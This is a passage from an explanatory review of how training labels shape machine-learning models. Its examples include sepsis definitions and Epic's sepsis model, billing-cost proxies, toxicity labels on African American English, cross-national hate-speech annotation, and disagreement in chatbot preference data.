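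The two sides are closer on what to show doctors. Cohen and colleagues suggest naming each prediction after its source, such as "NIH Pneumonia", and displaying the outputs of several models side by side. Nichyporuk and colleagues' model can produce such alternatives from a single network. A hospital can also adapt a model to its scanner without teaching it local labelling habits, by having annotators label a sample of the hospital's images under the rules used for the original training data, though this costs more than using existing reports.

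## Clinical records and patient outcomes: labels taken from routine care

Labels for chest X-rays start with a radiologist's description of the image. Many other medical models learn from diagnosis codes, drug orders and bills, which hospitals produce for their own purposes. These labels cost almost nothing and cover every patient, but they depend on what the hospital did. A patient gets the code for a disease only if a doctor looks for the disease and names it, and someone enters the code.

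### What a diagnosis code leaves out

*Strategies to Address the Lack of Labeled Data for Supervised Machine Learning* (Humbert-Droz, Mukherjee and Gevaert, 2022) describes models trained on diagnosis codes to find symptoms such as cough in the notes of heart patients at Stanford. Doctors typically code a symptom only when they cannot link it to a definite diagnosis, so a patient who coughs because of pneumonia is likely to have a code for pneumonia and none for cough. Humbert-Droz and colleagues point out that a missing code does not show that the patient did not have the symptom.

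They expected a large enough training set to balance out the poor labels. That works for random errors but not for one-sided errors such as omissions. In their experiments, recall (sensitivity) improved by 10% on average when they replaced the codes with labels from a program that searched the notes for mentions of each symptom.

Sepsis codes are just as uneven. *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis* reviewed 38 ways of identifying sepsis from codes. Their sensitivity ranged from 5.9% to 82.3%, and typically only half the patients they identified had sepsis. Coding habits also change over time. According to *Sepsis in silico*, US hospitals recorded sepsis increasingly often before 2017, while codes for the infections that usually cause it stayed level or became rarer. Greater awareness and financial incentives may explain more of the rise than any change in the disease. Two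 equally ill patients could then have different labels because they were admitted a few years apart.

### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so researchers often compute the label from several entries in the record. The three most common definitions in the United States all require signs that organs are failing, but differ in what else they require:

| Definition | Main requirement besides failing organs | Main use |
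|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | A culture (a test for microbes) and antibiotics close together in time | Research |
| SEP-1 | At least two signs of inflammation | Medicare's quality reporting |
| Adult Sepsis Event | A blood culture and four days of antibiotics | National surveillance |

Doctors decide whether to order cultures and antibiotics, so a label that depends on those orders varies with local practice. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients who have an infection and failing organs. If doctors order cultures and antibiotics for 90% of them at one hospital and 60% at the other, 900 patients at the first and 600 at the second will be labelled as sepsis cases under Sepsis-3. If the second hospital's doctors mostly overlook elderly patients without a fever, a model trained there will learn to give them low scores. A test at the same hospital would count those low scores as correct.

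Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition of sepsis affects a model's score in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They trained a model on Sepsis-3 labels from Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and ran it on 198,494 later visits without showing staff the results. The last column gives the share of flagged patients who met the definition, at a cut-off that balances missed cases against false alarms.

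| Definition used for scoring | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The AUC was highest for SEP-1, a definition that the model had not been trained on. The patients who meet it are a smaller and sicker group, of whom 21.9% died in hospital, and very sick patients are easier to rank above everyone else. A higher AUC can therefore mean that the definition leaves out the difficult cases.

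Each definition also limits which patients can be labelled as having sepsis. Among patients discharged from the emergency department, 374 met the Sepsis-3 definition and only 6 met the Adult Sepsis Event definition, because few had the required four days of antibiotics in the hospital's records.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found higher AUCs for models tested against diagnosis codes than for those tested against Sepsis-3. It treats the two as different targets, since codes mostly reflect cases that doctors later confirmed, while Sepsis-3 is closer to the first physical signs.

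### Changing the definition used for training

The Sepsis-3 definition does not specify when sepsis begins. Researchers have used the moment when organs start to fail, the moment when doctors first suspect infection, or whichever comes earlier. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) trained three types of model on each definition of onset, using intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The models predicted every hour whether sepsis would begin within the next six hours.

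The researchers left out patients whose sepsis began within four hours of arrival, so each reading excluded different people. They then repeated the analysis with the strictest exclusions for all three. The table gives the AUC before and after this change:

| Start of sepsis | Boosted trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs start to fail | 0.832 → 0.832 | 0.805 → 0.796 | 0.799 → 0.785 |
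| Doctors suspect infection | 0.869 → 0.851 | 0.856 → 0.805 | 0.844 → 0.795 |
| Whichever comes earlier | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

Before the exclusions matched, the choice of definition affected performance more than the choice of model. The worst type of model under the easiest definition (0.844) beat the best type under the hardest (0.829). Once the exclusions matched, the gap between definitions shrank from 0.063 to 0.012 for the neural network and from 0.040 to 0.022 for the boosted trees. Most of the definition's apparent effect on the neural network therefore came from which patients remained in the data. The test sets had only 140 to 317 admissions, so the remaining differences are uncertain.

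A model that perfectly predicts when a patient will meet the Sepsis-3 criteria could still warn clinicians too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria, so a warning six hours before that point would come an hour after they wanted to act. However, all eight patients had sepsis, so the survey does not measure how many patients without it these clinicians would have treated.

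### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known example of a model trained on labels from routine care. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released it in 2018 to give each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic labelled patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that billing varies between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases. The label therefore reflected which cases clinicians recognised and when they recognised them.

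In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and others at Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They defined sepsis using criteria from the national surveillance and Medicare programmes, which still relied partly on diagnosis codes but also required physical signs. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic reported.

At Michigan's usual cut-off, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but caught only 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it caught, so the model rarely found cases they had missed.

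According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that Michigan had not tuned the model as required and had chosen a low cut-off, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more than the 67% of cases the model already missed, and it would not change the AUC. Epic also rejected the description of the model as secret, since its customers could see the formula.

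Singh attributed the disagreement to the definition and timing of sepsis and did not call Epic's analysis wrong. The Michigan study changed both and also used a different hospital's patients, so it could not show which change had lowered the AUC.

### Scores before and after doctors act

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues isolated the effect of timing by varying which scores they counted while keeping the model, the 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and the definition of sepsis the same. They also trained a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments and patients' histories but none of the doctors' orders.

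| Scores counted | AUC, Epic | Sensitivity, Epic | Flagged patients with sepsis, Epic | AUC, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | – |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Also before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis) before the patient met the definition. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise the score. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, said in a news release that the team suspected some of the model's input data reflected what doctors already believed (quoted in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, Becker's Hospital Review).

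Part of the fall occurs because less information is available early in a stay. The AUC of the simple model, which did not use orders, fell by 0.09. Epic's fell by 0.15, so perhaps the extra 0.06 reflects its dependence on what doctors had done.

The scoring method may also have lowered every AUC in the last two rows. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the end point. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition after 5 hours, when they had about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis typically went home after 86 hours, when they had about 258. If scores were random numbers, the highest of 258 would exceed the highest of 15 about 95% of the time, giving an AUC of 0.05. Real scores change slowly, so the effect must be much smaller, but it may help explain an AUC below 0.5.

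Epic responded that other organisations had used the model in different ways and reported benefits for patients. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alerts began. That study identified sepsis from billing codes. Suppose a hospital codes 100 cases a year and 20 of the patients die. If alerts lead doctors to recognise an additional 50 milder cases, of whom one dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% although no deaths have been prevented. Butler and colleagues describe a similar effect in cancer, where more sensitive tests change the stage patients are assigned without changing their health.

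### The second version of the model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Epic replaced the old label with Sepsis-3, but told Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that no definition of sepsis is universally accepted. It also changed the type of model and let each hospital train the model further on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

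Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. All four used Sepsis-3 for scoring and had adapted the model to their own patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
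| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Typical number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| Cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits, and the new one did better at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is much better evidence of early warning than there was for the old version.

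The sites still differed a lot. A patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when it develops during a long and complicated stay, which would favour Emory and MetroHealth. Laboratory routines also affected which patients were included in the test. Without a blood count, the model is unreliable in the first hour, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis definition in that hour and had no count, including almost a third of the cases at Michigan.

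The alerts can also affect the labels. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet Sepsis-3, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the sites switched to the new version. But all four sites had already been using the old version's alerts, so the earlier rate may have included the same effect.

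In a statement that the journalist Anuja Vaidya reported in 2026, an Epic spokesperson cited these results and said that local training addresses the differences between sites. Local training helps a model fit a hospital's patients, but the model also learns when that hospital's doctors order cultures. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out anyone who did not receive both a culture and antibiotics, so the AUC cannot measure whether the model finds patients whom doctors never treated.

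### Separating definition, case mix and timing

Published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Studies that changed one thing at a time give a rough idea of why:

| What changed | What stayed the same | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Which scores counted | First version, Michigan patients, definition | 0.47 to 0.87 |
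| Health system | First version, Sepsis-3 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| All visits, or only admissions from the emergency department | Second version, Sepsis-3 | 0.89 and 0.75 |
| Definition used for scoring | Second version, same visits | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Start of sepsis used for training and scoring | Boosted trees, same exclusions | 0.83 to 0.85 |

Timing had the largest effect. Counting late scores gave the first version a higher AUC at Michigan than Epic had reported. Timing alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one in the 2021 study, although this does not prove it did.

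The mix of patients also mattered more than the definition. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis and most were easy to rank as low risk, which raised the AUC for the whole group. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a comparison of hospitals in which the model's first version did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. However, differences between hospitals include differences in care, because Sepsis-3 depends on doctors' orders at all of them.

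Dutta and colleagues report that their model did not get significantly worse when they counted only scores from before doctors recognised sepsis. That holds when recognition is marked by orders for cultures and antibiotics, but when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

It is unclear how much the billing-based training label harmed the first version. Epic changed the label, the type of model and the training data together, so any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement. A direct test would train the same type of model on the same patients twice, once with each label, and score both versions against doctors' reviews of the full records.

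### Reported pain instead of expert grades

Sepsis labels depend on whether doctors acted, while expert grades may all follow a scale that leaves something out. Adding more experts who use the same scale would not reveal the omission, because finding it requires information from outside the scale.

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, used patients' own reports of pain for this purpose. Black patients and lower-income patients report more knee pain than others whose X-rays have the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade for osteoarthritis. Either the extra pain comes from outside the knee, such as from stress, or the grade misses something inside it.

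The researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the knee X-ray alone. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's prediction accounted for 43%. If Black patients' average pain were 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, the gap would be 9.1 points between patients with the same grade and 5.7 points between patients with the same prediction. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grade did not capture, and radiologists' agreement on the grades would not reveal this omission.

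One objection is that pain is subjective, as Tradeoffs' *This algorithm can help docs better ID pain in Black patients* (2021) notes. Each patient is in effect the only annotator of their own case, and groups may use the pain scale differently. That difference should not be visible in a knee, so a network would struggle to learn it from X-rays. But networks can pick up unexpected clues, such as which hospital took the image. If the network could identify a patient's race or clinic from the image, it could predict higher pain for that group without finding any cause in the knee. Comparing patients within one group and one clinic would guard against this.

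Even so, the radiologists may have applied the scale correctly, since it measures visible joint damage. It would be a mistake to treat the grade as a complete measure of what is wrong with the knee when deciding who needs treatment. A better prediction of pain also doesn't show that surgery would relieve it. Testing that would require following patients after treatment.

### Cost instead of health need

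A label can be recorded correctly and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

Sicker patients do cost more on average, but Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Because the program predicted cost well, it gave Black patients scores that were too low for how ill they were. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, and Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this share would rise to 46.5% if the program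 selected equally ill patients of both races.

Checking whether labellers agreed would not have revealed the problem, because two accountants would record the same cost. The researchers found it by taking patients to whom the program gave the same score and comparing them on measures of health it had not been trained to predict, such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

Training new models on the same data with different labels changed which patients would get help. Among the 3% of patients with the highest predictions, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. But the count of chronic conditions also comes from medical records, and patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed, so this label may still understate how ill they are.

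Cost is a reasonable label for some purposes. An insurer planning next year's budget needs to predict spending, including the effects of unequal access. The error was to use the same prediction to decide who needed care.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Treatment affects outcomes such as organ failure or death, even though these outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain kind of pneumonia would develop organ failure if doctors delayed antibiotics, and 10 would if doctors gave them immediately. At a hospital that treats all such patients immediately, the recorded risk is 10%, and a model trained on its records will predict a fairly low risk for these patients.

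The prediction is correct for that hospital as long as its doctors keep treating everyone immediately. If another hospital waits for an alert before giving antibiotics, the true risk there is 40%, but the model still outputs 10% and may never raise the alert. Adding more records from the first hospital would not help, since they contain almost no untreated patients. Developers would need to know what treatment each patient received and why, or to include records from hospitals where doctors treat similar patients differently.

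## Language and preference labels from different populations

Doctors can often check a diagnosis against a biopsy or the later course of the disease. Annotators have no such check when they judge whether a tweet is offensive or which of two chatbot answers is better, so their mistakes are harder to distinguish from legitimate differences of opinion.

### African American English and toxicity labels

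In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets, one of 24,783 and one of 99,996, which crowd workers had labelled for toxic language. A program used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

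The correlation does not prove that annotators treated the dialects differently. The search for the smaller collection started from 1,000 terms in a hate speech database, which may include slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed. If the search found tweets in the dialect mainly when they contained such words, the correlation would be high even if annotators treated the dialects equally.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white Americans. For the label "abusive" in the larger collection, the corresponding rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

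The classifiers were therefore harsher on the dialect than the annotators had been. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English but misjudged nearly half of the inoffensive ones, so at most about 12% of the tweets in the dialect can have been labelled inoffensive. The dialect's vocabulary was strong evidence of an "offensive" label, so borderline tweets in the dialect got high offensiveness scores. Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the classifier was less accurate on the other tweets (87.5%).

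The pattern carried over to a separate collection of 56 million tweets, where both classifiers gave the toxic label more than twice as high a probability for tweets in African American English. On tweets by people who had stated their own race, the first classifier predicted "offensive" 1.5 times as often for African American authors as for white authors. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons assume both groups' tweets are equally toxic. A separate study, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. These error rates may not apply to current systems, but anyone who trains on the old labels still risks teaching a model the same association.

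In an experiment on 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would label differently if they knew more about the author. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

| Information shown to annotators | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

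The wording of the question mattered at least as much as the extra information, and all the decreases were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Some of the original labels may therefore reflect missing information, as when radiologists see a new X-ray without the earlier one. But the annotators, about 75% of whom were white, may also have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment did not compare their answers with those of people who speak the dialect, so it does not establish which labels were right.

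### The same posts in five countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *CReHate*, had people in Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts as hate speech or not. Each country's label was the majority vote of five annotators. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts, and pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average.

Most of this disagreement would have occurred without any national differences. When Lee and colleagues formed groups of five at random from all the annotators, pairs of groups agreed on about 81% of posts, so grouping people by country added only about two percentage points of disagreement on average. The effect varied between countries: annotators from Singapore and South Africa agreed with each other about seven points less often than random groups did, while those from the United Kingdom agreed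 with those from the United States and Australia slightly more often.

Singapore's annotators also agreed least with one another, so chance may have decided more of their majority votes. The researchers recruited annotators in Singapore and the United States through different platforms from those used elsewhere, so differences between platforms could look like differences between countries. They told annotators to consider how people of their nationality would see each post, which may have exaggerated national differences.

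Lee and colleagues trained separate models on each country's labels. The models' predictions agreed on 82.1% of test posts on average, slightly more than the labels did. They also trained models on all the labels together, with a tag naming the country, much as Nichyporuk and colleagues gave their network the name of the clinical trial. This raised the F1 score by up to 8.2 points, although the combined models also had five times as many labels. A 2023 version of GPT-4, which was not trained on these labels, matched the US labels 80.6% of the time and Singapore's 74.7%. Asking it whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" did not bring its answers closer to Singapore's labels.

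*EPIC*, a study of irony in 3,000 short online exchanges, tested models trained on one nationality's labels against that group's own labels and against labels pooled from everyone. If the models had learned a national sense of irony, they should have done better on their own group's labels. Four of the five did worse:

| Nationality of annotators | F1 on own group's labels | F1 on pooled labels |
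|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.435 | 0.497 |
| US | 0.461 | 0.516 |
| Irish | 0.521 | 0.535 |
| Indian | 0.432 | 0.466 |
| UK | 0.533 | 0.507 |

The test was unfair because each exchange had, on average, fewer than five labels across five nationalities. A "national" label was therefore often one person's opinion, which is harder to predict than a majority vote. *Does Anyone see the Irony here?* (Frenda, Lo and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that such models do learn a group's cues. It found that models trained on US and Australian labels were more likely to label a text ironic if it expressed negative feelings.

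*GENDIS* (2026) tested transfer to new countries more directly, using YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Models did far worse on a country left out of their training data, especially India. But both the comments and the annotators differed between countries, so the drop cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

*Multi3Hate* (2024) avoided this problem by having people in several countries label the same memes. US labels agreed most with German labels and least with Indian and Chinese ones. Seven people with ties to both the United States and India then explained why the two countries' labels differed, and 10.3% of their reasons fell under "annotation ambiguity". This is weak evidence that culture caused the other differences, because asking people why two cultures disagree invites cultural explanations.

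### Describing a feature and judging a violation

Even within one population, labels depend on whether annotators are describing something or judging it. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure in the dress code or high sugar content in the meal policy.

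One group of crowd workers said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker marked any of the features. Another group read the rule, said whether the photo or comment broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Each rule had 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 workers from each group labelled every one.

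The factual answers produced more violations than direct judgments of violation did under all four rules, so judging a violation is not just a matter of checking the facts. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments, 37.8% of the meals, and 63.3% of the meals whose factual labels were disputed.

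Errors adding up across features could explain part of this gap. If workers wrongly marked each absent feature 10% of the time, 27% of harmless objects would count as violations, because one wrong mark out of three is enough. But workers who judged violations also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which this effect cannot explain. People justifying a judgement may name only their main reason, however, which could account for the lower rates.

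Balagopalan and colleagues also tested other explanations. Telling the first group the purpose, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether workers judged the violation before or after the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. For example, an annotator who thinks a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation should report a violation only when at least 67% sure, instead of 50%. If that annotator is 60% sure that a skirt is short, they would describe it as short but not report a violation.

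The researchers trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them against people's judgements of violations. Under all four rules, models trained on factual labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms. The average loss of accuracy was as large as that from randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or removing 50% to 95% of the data. Unlike random errors, the difference between the two kinds of label does not average out.

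The comparison favours models trained on judgements of violations, because the test labels were collected by asking the same question. This is the right test for software meant to enforce a rule as people would. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should judge this way. A developer with only factual labels could try raising the model's cut-off, but the gap varied between rules, so choosing the new cut-off would still require some judgements of violations.

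### Split votes on chatbot answers

Developers of chat models also need labels for quality. Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the chat model to produce responses that get high rewards. The standard formula, called Bradley–Terry, turns the rewards r for responses A and B into a probability:

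P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A's reward is 1.1 higher, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 75%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined how often annotators disagree in two such datasets. After leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found opposing preferences in 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs to work out the likely causes, of which a pair could have several:

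| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. However, they inferred the causes from the text, and a difference in length between two responses may not be why annotators disagreed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some annotators have only a weak preference, or none until someone asks. Asking them again later would help distinguish settled preferences from answers made up on the spot.

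Reward models often treat split votes as if annotators had agreed. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points when they strongly preferred different responses. Training on every annotator's label instead of the combined label did not solve this.

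Part of the problem is that one number per response cannot show how much people disagree about it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts votes into a "soft" label, counting each tie as half a vote for both sides. With two votes for A, one for B and one tie, A's label is 2.5 / 4, or 0.625. Four ties give 0.5, as do two votes for each side, even though the first group is indifferent and the second is divided. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to predict a range of rewards for each response. Their models identified split votes with an AUC 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models.

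How developers combine votes also affects whose preferences the labels reflect. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. With one annotator per pair, 60% of the labels favour the short answer. A majority vote of three annotators raises that share to 65%, and a vote of eleven raises it to 75%. The calculation is the same as for random errors, so majority voting reduces the influence of minority preferences along with that of mistakes.

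Outsiders can rarely tell whose preferences a chat model has learned. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis finding that major developers virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022. This information matters because who the annotators are and how their disagreements are handled can both change a model's behaviour, according to evidence cited in *Hidden Consensus* (2026). The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so its users could not study those disagreements.

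### The case for a single written standard

Some developers see disagreement among annotators as a sign that the instructions are incomplete. The best argument for this view is fairness to the people a decision affects. If a platform removes one post and keeps an identical one because different annotators saw them, users cannot know what it allows. With a written standard, users can challenge decisions that don't follow the rules, and developers can correct rules that produce bad results.

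Some of the retina specialists who disagreed about yellow deposits did so because they had applied a different distance limit. Unclear prompts cause a similar problem in preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. Clear labelling rules and checked labels improved scores on every benchmark. This is good evidence that contradictory labels can harm a model. However, these benchmarks usually count one response as correct, so they do not measure how well a model serves people who prefer the other.

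Written rules do not remove all disagreement. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, workers who had read the same rule still disagreed about whether it had been broken. Someone also has to write the standard, and if that person misunderstands a dialect, consistent enforcement can repeat the mistake in every decision.

### The case for keeping minority judgements

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers and argue in *The Consensus Trap* that treating annotators as "noisy sensors" assumes without proof that there is one right answer and that people who depart from it are wrong. When most annotators share a background, the majority vote reflects that background. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because workers who fear losing pay may give the answer they think the client wants.

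*EPIC* offers some evidence for this. White annotators agreed with the majority label more closely (average kappa 0.493) than Asian annotators (0.414), who were a minority of the group. Munir and colleagues also cite a study in which changing whose judgements counted altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

The review reads the literature qualitatively, so it cannot measure how often majority voting discards a legitimate view. Frequent disagreement does not show this either, because annotators' mistakes can also cause it. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) lists four language datasets in which annotators disagreed on 46% to 73% of items. If five people agreed on what irony is but each independently mislabelled 20% of texts, they would still disagree on 67% of them.

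A model trained on every annotator's labels may still represent minorities poorly. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms, most of them designed to predict individual annotators' answers, on 46 datasets. The algorithms made larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with others, but the number of labels an annotator had provided made no significant difference.

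This result may mean that current methods fail people with unusual views, or that some of these people answer carelessly and no method could predict them. Comparing each person's answers to the same questions weeks apart, as Abercrombie and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these explanations, although stable answers can still be mistaken. Chew and colleagues tested whether there is one shared truth or several, and their result was also mixed.

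### Which approach suits which task

A single standard is right when the label records a fact that does not depend on the annotators, such as whether a chatbot's arithmetic is correct. The experiment on African American English suggests that some toxicity labels also record such facts, because annotators may have mistaken a friendly greeting for an insult. Munir and colleagues cite disagreement of up to 71% about hate speech in conflict zones, and argue that resolving it requires discussion among local experts. Their argument supports adjudication by people who know the context, which is compatible with a single standard.

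A platform must either keep a post or remove it, so it also needs a single standard when it enforces a rule. Developers should ask annotators whether the post breaks the rule and include people who know the dialect or country involved. They should also keep the individual labels, which can show that the rule is vague or that one group reads it differently. A majority vote among annotators cannot settle whether the same rule should apply in Singapore and the United States, because that is a policy decision.

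Majority labels are hardest to justify when the question is about people's own reactions or tastes. The correct answer to "Is this offensive to you?" depends on the person, as does the choice between a short and a detailed reply. For these tasks, developers can predict the spread of answers or adapt to the individual user. A chat model can also ask how much detail the user wants. But Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges tend to penalise chat models for asking such questions, because the judges pick a winner even when people are divided.

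## Audits: what checks on labels can and cannot reveal

Developers usually score a model on cases held out of training. The same annotators normally label the training and test cases, following the same rules. A held-out test therefore measures how well the model predicts those annotators' labels, and a systematic error in the labels raises the score of any model that has learned it.

Suppose 1,000 test X-rays include 300 patients with pneumonia, and the annotators overlook 100 of them, all with a faint shadow behind the heart. The labels are then wrong for 10% of the cases. Four models could score as follows:

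| Model | Matches the test labels | Right about the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats every label, including the 100 errors | 100% | 90% |
| Repeats the 100 errors and makes 20 others | 98% | 88% |
| Corrects 50 of the 100 errors and makes 20 others | 93% | 93% |
| Is right about every patient | 90% | 100% |

A developer who ranked the models by test score would put the perfect model last. The 100 pneumonias that the annotators missed would count as its false positives and reduce its measured specificity to 88%.

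Random errors distort the comparison much less. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, no model could predict which ones. A perfect model would score about 90%, and a model that was right about 93% of patients would score about 84%, so the perfect model would correctly rank higher.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a widely used collection of 400,000 scanned pages. The pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies and are sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers spent about two years comparing every page with written criteria, and the project lead reviewed every page that they rejected or were unsure about. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, and roughly half of the mislabelled pages fitted none of the 16 categories.

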